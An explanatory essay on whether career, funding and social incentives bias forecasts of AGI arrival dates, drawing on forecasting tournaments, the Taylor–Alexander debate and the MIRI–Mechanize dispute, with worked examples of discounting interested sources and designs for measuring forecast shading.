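Superforecasters have a personal stake in when AI will forecast better than they do, and might prefer to believe that it's far off, but in a survey published in February 2026 they expected it sooner than other groups did. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, while the other groups' medians were 2030 and 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Even 2028 was probably too late. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's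 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably drawn level. The forecaster Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Silver's error is the kind that a threatened expert might make, but the superforecasters as a group didn't share it.

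Yudkowsky suspects a different incentive, which is that Open Philanthropy signaled to forecasters, perhaps unintentionally, that it preferred forecasts of later dates and lower risk. As evidence, he says that its contest for criticism of its views awarded all the money to entries arguing in that direction. Another participant in the discussion replied that the tournament's superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff did, so a wish to please the staff should have pushed their forecasts toward earlier dates. The participant also cited Steinhardt's contest as a separate case of the same error, but Steinhardt then said that Open Philanthropy had paid for that contest too.

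A habit of expecting little change explains more of the misses. The tournament's individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Superforecasters who earned that title on geopolitical questions will have learned to trust that rule, which fails badly on AI. One participant in Steinhardt's contests suspected that Hypermind encouraged the habit by displaying the current score, which gave uninformed forecasters a number to stay close to. But the habit can't explain why the same superforecasters overestimated growth in carbon capture.

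A related explanation is that forecasters did not follow trends. A second simple rule, which continued the current trend, also beat the tournament's individual forecasters, and the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, some people who underestimated the cybersecurity score had relied on the test's difficulty instead of extending its past results. Nardo thinks the people with the best records on AI built them by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the predictions sounded like science fiction. The same people did much worse on politics and culture, where they had no such lines to extend.

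But extending trends wouldn't have been enough. The expert panel's forecast of 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 already assumed that task length would double about every seven months, and AI nearly reached 3.4 hours within three weeks. Before Minerva, there was hardly any trend on MATH to extend.

Underestimates of spending probably explain much of the remaining error. Anyone who thought in 2022 that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 was bound to underestimate what companies could train. Cotra got investment right in her 2020 report, which predicted training runs of $1 billion by 2025, but her error about algorithms still made her median late.

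The best hint of an incentive in these results is the contrast between informal forecasts and tournament forecasts. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that AI researchers expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. A year later, the tournament's AI experts turned out to have forecast fairly well. Steinhardt suggested that his earlier impression came from informal hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked for numbers and paid a little for accuracy. He thought that effort explained part of the difference, and that experts who register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't. Fear of sounding foolish in front of a colleague could also have contributed, but it isn't possible to separate these three explanations with the available data.

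The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because almost all of them concern the same few years, and a single unexpected boom can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. In calmer years the errors may have gone the other way. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts from the period between the Dartmouth workshop and the first AI winter show much stronger signs of the same error.

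## Do the pressures toward early and late dates cancel, and how could anyone tell?

The AI boom surprised forecasters by enough to hide a bias of a few years in either direction, so we can't tell from their record which way incentives push them overall. It would take a coincidence for the pressures toward early and late dates to cancel and leave the average forecast about right.

### What cancelling requires

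Opposite biases cancel in an average forecast only if multiplying the size of each by the share of forecasters who have it gives the same number. Evidence that both pressures exist doesn't show that they cancel.

Suppose everyone in a survey would honestly say 2040, but a need for funding makes some of them say 2037 and fear of ridicule makes the rest say 2045. If 60% are three years early and 40% are five years late, the average error is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 years late. A different split would change the average error.

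| Share who say 2037 | Share who say 2045 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2040.2 | 2037 |
| 80% | 20% | 2038.6 | 2037 |
| 40% | 60% | 2041.8 | 2045 |

Suppose the true date is 2040, and 80% of forecasters say 2037 while 20% say 2045. Their average is 1.4 years early. The biases would cancel only if 62.5% said 2037 and the rest said 2045. A bigger survey doesn't help, because 4,000 people with the same mix of answers have the same average error as 40.

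The median, which most surveys report, can be less accurate than the average. In the 60–40 survey, the average is nearly right but the median is three years early, because the middle person belongs to the larger group. Real forecasters' honest dates vary, so the median would not shift as much, but biases that cancel in the average may still not cancel in the median.

Survey respondents may also not be representative of the field. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. A critic of one poll of AI safety leaders complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, then asked them to read memos by central members of the same group. The critic guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

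Many people never see an average of the forecasts. Someone who hears only the forecasters who fear ridicule gets a date five years too late. People can also hear only dates that are too early. One forum user pointed out that some of the AI safety community's most prominent forecasts, including *AI 2027*, were for 2027. The user expected those dates to be much too early and thought Cotra deserved credit for publishing a later one.

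### Taylor and Alexander

When Alexander objected to Taylor's essay in 2019, much of the dispute was about whether evidence of one pressure shows the net effect of all of them. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years as evidence that the pressure toward early dates was having a large effect. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But he said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors, so a bias among executives was weak evidence about either group.

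His main argument was that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias toward long timelines, or toward either American political party. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a skilled writer could produce a persuasive essay about early bias 90% of the time, whether the overall bias was toward early or late dates. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a reader who began 50% confident that the overall bias was toward early dates should stay at 50%. If the writer would succeed only 45% of the time when the overall bias was toward late dates, the ratio would be 2 and the reader should move to 67%.

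Taylor replied that it would have been impossible to make an equally good case for the opposite bias without lying. In the same discussion, Kulveit gave three plausible pressures toward late dates in a few lines, which counts against Taylor's claim. But Kulveit's comment had no example as concrete as the Human Brain Project.

Taylor's other, stronger answer was that discovering a pressure toward late dates doesn't remove the pressure toward early ones. Courts hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases turn out to be better than others. This is a good defence of writing about one pressure at a time. But the word "scam" sounded like a verdict, and a court hears both sides before reaching one.

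Taylor and Alexander were partly answering different questions. A founder who raises €1.3 billion on a promise that fails is evidence that funders reward early dates. Finding out which way the whole field leans would require counting the people under each pressure and measuring how far it shifts their forecasts, and neither Taylor nor Alexander had those numbers. Taylor also acknowledged that the essay would have been very different, or not written at all, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed to have merit. Readers who found those arguments convincing therefore had little reason to accept the essay's conclusion about the overall bias.

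### Which side weighs more?

Others have tried to judge which pressure is stronger, and they disagree. A forum post from April 2025 predicted that AGI would be neither present nor imminent at the start of 2030, and described the people who expect it soon as an insular subculture. It said they keep telling one another shorter timelines, from ten years down to two, and reinforce one another's excitement or anxiety.

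If this is right, conformity pushes that community's dates earlier. But the post also relied on technical evidence, some of which is now out of date. The author stressed that leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. Later models have scored far higher, though the author had allowed that models might solve the puzzles within a few years without being close to AGI. The description of the community could still be accurate, but it is harder to check than a test score.

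Another forum user agreed that selection and bias push the AI safety community toward early dates, but thought the pressures pushing everyone else toward late dates were probably stronger. The user's examples were the wish not to sound like a crackpot, the wish to sound like a sober sceptic, and ignorance of the history of technology. Ignorance is not an incentive, so changing what people gain from their forecasts would not remove it.

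Both users could be right, since one was describing a small community and the other mostly everyone else. The small community's forecasts might be five years too early and the public's ten years too late, in which case a survey's result would depend on who answered it.

People also disagree about which side has put more work into its arguments. One argument for scepticism is that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case for early, dangerous AGI while no comparable community has built the case against it, so an uncommitted reader would find the case for early AGI more persuasive than they should. A critic replied that academia rewards papers that expose the limits of AI systems, and that the relevant measure is the number of hours researchers spend on each side, whether or not they form a community.

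Someone can accept that incentives bias AGI forecasts and still think the forecasts may be right. One reader of Taylor's essay thought that incentives pushed dates earlier, and quite strongly, but still gave short timelines a significant probability on other grounds.

### MIRI and Mechanize

A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it is to compare even two sets of incentives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and the founders thought it offered no meaningful evidence for this.

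After someone reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on an effective altruism forum, many commenters discussed motives. Nick Laing found the essay hard to read in good faith because its writers' business was to accelerate AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic applied to both sides. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and its donations would probably dry up if they announced that the risk was low.

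Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought the two incentives were far from equal. He argued that MIRI's salaries were not unusual for the industry, since a safety researcher at OpenAI could start on $310,000 to $460,000 plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, but that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another user replied that MIRI's salaries were still very high compared with those in other charitable or academic work.

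A small chance of a fortune may also tempt people less than the size of the fortune suggests, because each extra dollar matters less the richer someone is. One participant assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending. Then a 1% chance of spending 100 times as much adds about 0.05 to expected well-being (0.01 × ln 100), while a certain doubling adds about 0.69 (ln 2). The salary could therefore be the stronger incentive, although Kwa doubted that Yudkowsky would lose it by changing his mind.

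Both sides offered their histories as evidence. Yudkowsky said that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so he would feel freer to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told his main funder, who had been paying him to build AI as fast as possible, that making it safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not finish in time.

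Barnett said he had publicly doubted arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He also thought people's social circles influence them much more than money does. These histories make it unlikely that either man adopted his view to profit from it. They don't show how easily either could abandon it now. Another user, Nick K., pointed out that people will make substantial sacrifices to keep a consistent story about themselves.

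The dispute was about extinction, not dates, and the two organisations' financial interests may not conflict over dates. One participant said that MIRI's donors see a significant chance of AI destroying the world within 5 to 20 years. Those donors would have less reason to give if AGI were 50 years away, and Mechanize's investors would presumably like automation to come soon. If both organisations gain from early dates, averaging their forecasts would not cancel any resulting bias.

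### How much to discount an interested source

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is late for someone who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind. If people at AI companies gain from early dates, this forecast goes against Erdil's interest, so it deserves more weight than an early date from Erdil would.

Suppose a reader thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before 2035 or later. A neutral expert gets the answer right 70% of the time and reports it honestly. A founder's private view is just as accurate, but when the founder expects a late date, half the time they claim to expect an early one to please investors.

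The founder predicts AGI before 2035 85% of the time if it is coming by then (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 65% of the time if it isn't (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The likelihood ratio for an early date is 0.85/0.65, or 1.3, from the founder and 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, from the neutral expert. The table shows the probability the reader should assign to AGI before 2035 after hearing each answer. It also includes a better-informed founder who is right 85% of the time but shades just as often.

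| Source | After hearing "before 2035" | After hearing "2035 or later" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert, right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Founder, right 70% of the time | 57% | 30% |
| Founder, right 85% of the time | 62% | 15% |

The founder's early date changes the reader's estimate much less than the neutral expert's early date does. But the founder's late date deserves no discount, since everyone in this example who says "late" believes it. A late date from the well-informed founder is the most informative answer in the table. If the founder's interests also affect what they believe, a late date may deserve even more weight, because it probably took stronger evidence to convince them.

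A source's strong interest in a claim is no reason to believe the opposite. If the founder always said "before 2035", the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the reader should ignore the statement rather than treat it as evidence that AGI is far off. Alexander made the same point to Taylor with the saying that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence".

To use this method, a reader has to know which date the forecaster's interests favor. A founder who fears regulation may prefer a late date, and then the reader would have to discount a late forecast instead of an early one. The reader also needs to know how often people shade their forecasts to suit their interests, and nobody has measured that for AGI. The 50% in the example is invented, and a reader who dislikes the founder could easily choose 90%.

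### Why guessing at motives can mislead

Six days after Taylor's essay appeared, Alexander made a general case against this kind of reasoning in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He argued that a critic can find a bias on either side of almost any question. For instance, decades of science fiction might make some people favour a moon colony, while dislike of technology might make others oppose one.

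People also notice mainly the biases that work against them. In an experiment Alexander cites, pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought a video meant to be neutral favoured the other side. Someone with short timelines may similarly see fear of ridicule everywhere and think funding hardly matters.

Alexander adds that the people with the most at stake may also know the most, so it is easy to trust them more or less depending on which helps one's own side. Company leaders, for example, have obvious interests in AI but forecast its recent progress better than most other groups did. People accused of bias can also do little about it beyond re-examining their opinion, which will probably still seem right to them.

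Comments on Alexander's 2026 article about Cotra's forecast give a small example of how easily people can change their explanations of bias to fit the result. One reader had thought that many estimates were too early because people wanted to live long enough to see AGI. After the article showed that Cotra's date was too late, the reader decided that the biases had worked in the opposite direction. A motive chosen after seeing the error can't help predict the next one. Another commenter reported that adjusting for people's motives, rather than relying on their statements and track records, had repeatedly been easy to justify but misleading.

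The quarrel over Mechanize also drew attention away from the essay's arguments. A week into the discussion, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with the essay's substance. Participants then argued about whether an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, until a moderator suggested spending more time on the arguments.

Laing still thought motives were worth discussing in extreme cases, such as tobacco companies, and especially in a field as speculative as AI safety. *Caution On Bias Arguments* also allows mentioning a bias if it will surprise people, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. Alexander also encourages people to look for their own biases, which they know more about and can respond to by seeking out better arguments from the other side.

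How much a motive matters also depends on whether the forecaster has published their reasoning. Readers can check an argument about computing power regardless of who wrote it, but they can judge an unexplained date of 2045 by little except the forecaster's record and interests.

### Asking what people hold back

Alexander suggested to Taylor that someone could survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. This would give a count of how many feel pressure in each direction. If 40% felt unable to give a date before 2035 at work and 10% felt unable to give one after 2060, the pressure toward late dates would affect more people than the pressure toward early ones. The count wouldn't show how far either pressure moves forecasts. Nobody seems to have run this survey, though individuals sometimes volunteer the information. One forum user, for example, described social pressure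 in their circle to accept an argument by Soares.

People may also hide their discomfort in a survey. One remedy is to give half the participants a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I expect AGI sooner than I would admit to colleagues". Participants report only how many statements are true of them, which hides whether each person agrees with the extra one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group agree with it. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

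Comparing signed answers with anonymous ones would measure by how many years researchers shade their dates, but it would need a large sample. If the dates have a standard deviation of 15 years and signing makes them three years later on average, the experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With a standard deviation of 30 years, it needs about 1,600. The comparison would also not detect motivated reasoning.

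Surveys that ask people to guess their colleagues' answers have come closest to the subject of AGI dates, but their results conflict. The AI experts in Caviola and Saad's survey underestimated how confident their peers were that digital minds would exist by 2040. The same experts also guessed their peers' predictions of what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one. Those guesses were only 3.6 points too low, which could easily be chance.

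*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked a much larger group, about 270 AI researchers, to guess when their peers expected an AI with subjective experience. The researchers' median estimate of the chance by 2034 was 25%, but they typically guessed that the median would be 50%. They typically guessed 2050 as the year by which their peers expected the chance to reach 50%, which was right. If researchers were hiding early dates from one another, both guesses should have implied later dates than their peers actually expected. These results count against pluralistic ignorance about conscious AI, but people may still misjudge their colleagues' dates for AGI.

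A community can misjudge its members' views on related subjects. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed in 2024. In a reply to a reader, AE Studio said the community's guesses about which causes its members favoured were clearly wrong.

Sudden changes in which timelines are respectable offer another test. In the 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argued that only opinions from before ChatGPT could show whether the funder had resisted social pressure. After ChatGPT, a forecaster could lose credibility for giving a median more than 30 years away and no longer risked much by giving an earlier one.

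Researchers could estimate the effect of weaker stigma after ChatGPT by comparing groups. Suppose academics' median moved 15 years earlier, while the median of people with no colleagues in AI to impress moved eight years earlier. Weaker stigma might explain the extra seven years. But academics might also have understood the news better, so the comparison would need groups with similar knowledge.

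### Bets and investments

A bet gives people a reason to act on what they really believe, and some people have bet on AI timelines. One participant in the Mechanize discussion had made an 8:1 bet with Kokotajlo that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than his previous forecast. Another offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

A bet shows only the minimum confidence each side should have. Someone who risks $8 to win $1 should be at least 89% confident of winning, while the other person needs to be only 11% confident, so the bet doesn't reveal either person's median forecast. Someone willing to lose money for publicity may be less confident than the odds imply.

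Winnings from a bet on AGI may also be worthless to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone. The doubter can solve this by paying first. Suppose a doubter gives a believer $1,000 now, and the believer promises to repay $2,000 in 2036 if AGI hasn't arrived. A believer who sees a 70% chance of AGI by then expects to repay $600. But the believer might get better terms from a bank, and the doubter might earn more by investing the $1,000. A refusal to bet therefore doesn't prove that someone is insincere.

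Investments can involve much larger sums. The April 2025 forum post argued that the stock market did not expect AGI within five years. But share prices also depend on beliefs about competition, taxes and who will own the profits, so they don't show when investors expect AGI. Someone who buys AI shares because they expect AGI soon reveals that belief, but then has a financial reason to keep it. What they said before buying is therefore better evidence of what they thought than what they say afterwards.

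### Paying for accuracy

Political scientists have used payment to separate what people believe from what they say. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as whether the budget deficit rose under President Clinton. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank further. Markus Prior and colleagues also found in 2015 that payment reduced partisan gaps in answers about the economy.

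Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people supporting their own side rather than saying what they believed, and payments of a few cents or dollars were enough to stop this. The rest may have been sincere. Payment may also have made people think harder or guess which answer the researchers considered correct, so the reduction in disagreement doesn't measure insincerity alone.

The same design would work for AI forecasts that come due within a year. Researchers could ask academics, company employees and sceptics how long a software task AI will be able to complete 12 months from now, and pay a randomly chosen half of each group for accuracy. If payment made the academics' forecasts more optimistic and the company employees' less optimistic, both groups had probably been shading their forecasts, and researchers could compare the two changes to see whether the biases were equal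 in size.

Forecasting tournaments have paid people for accuracy on AI questions, but apparently without a randomly chosen unpaid group, so they can't show what the payment changed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still offers a hint. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. If the disagreement had been mostly for show, money should have reduced it, as it did between Democrats and Republicans. Both groups probably believed what they said, though one or both may have reached those beliefs through motivated reasoning.

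For questions that won't have answers for decades, the tournament paid people partly for predicting what other careful forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, can be applied before AGI arrives. It works well if everyone expects the others to report their honest best estimates. But if forecasters privately expect AGI in 2035 and each thinks the others will say 2045 because it sounds more respectable, the best way to earn the money is to say 2045.
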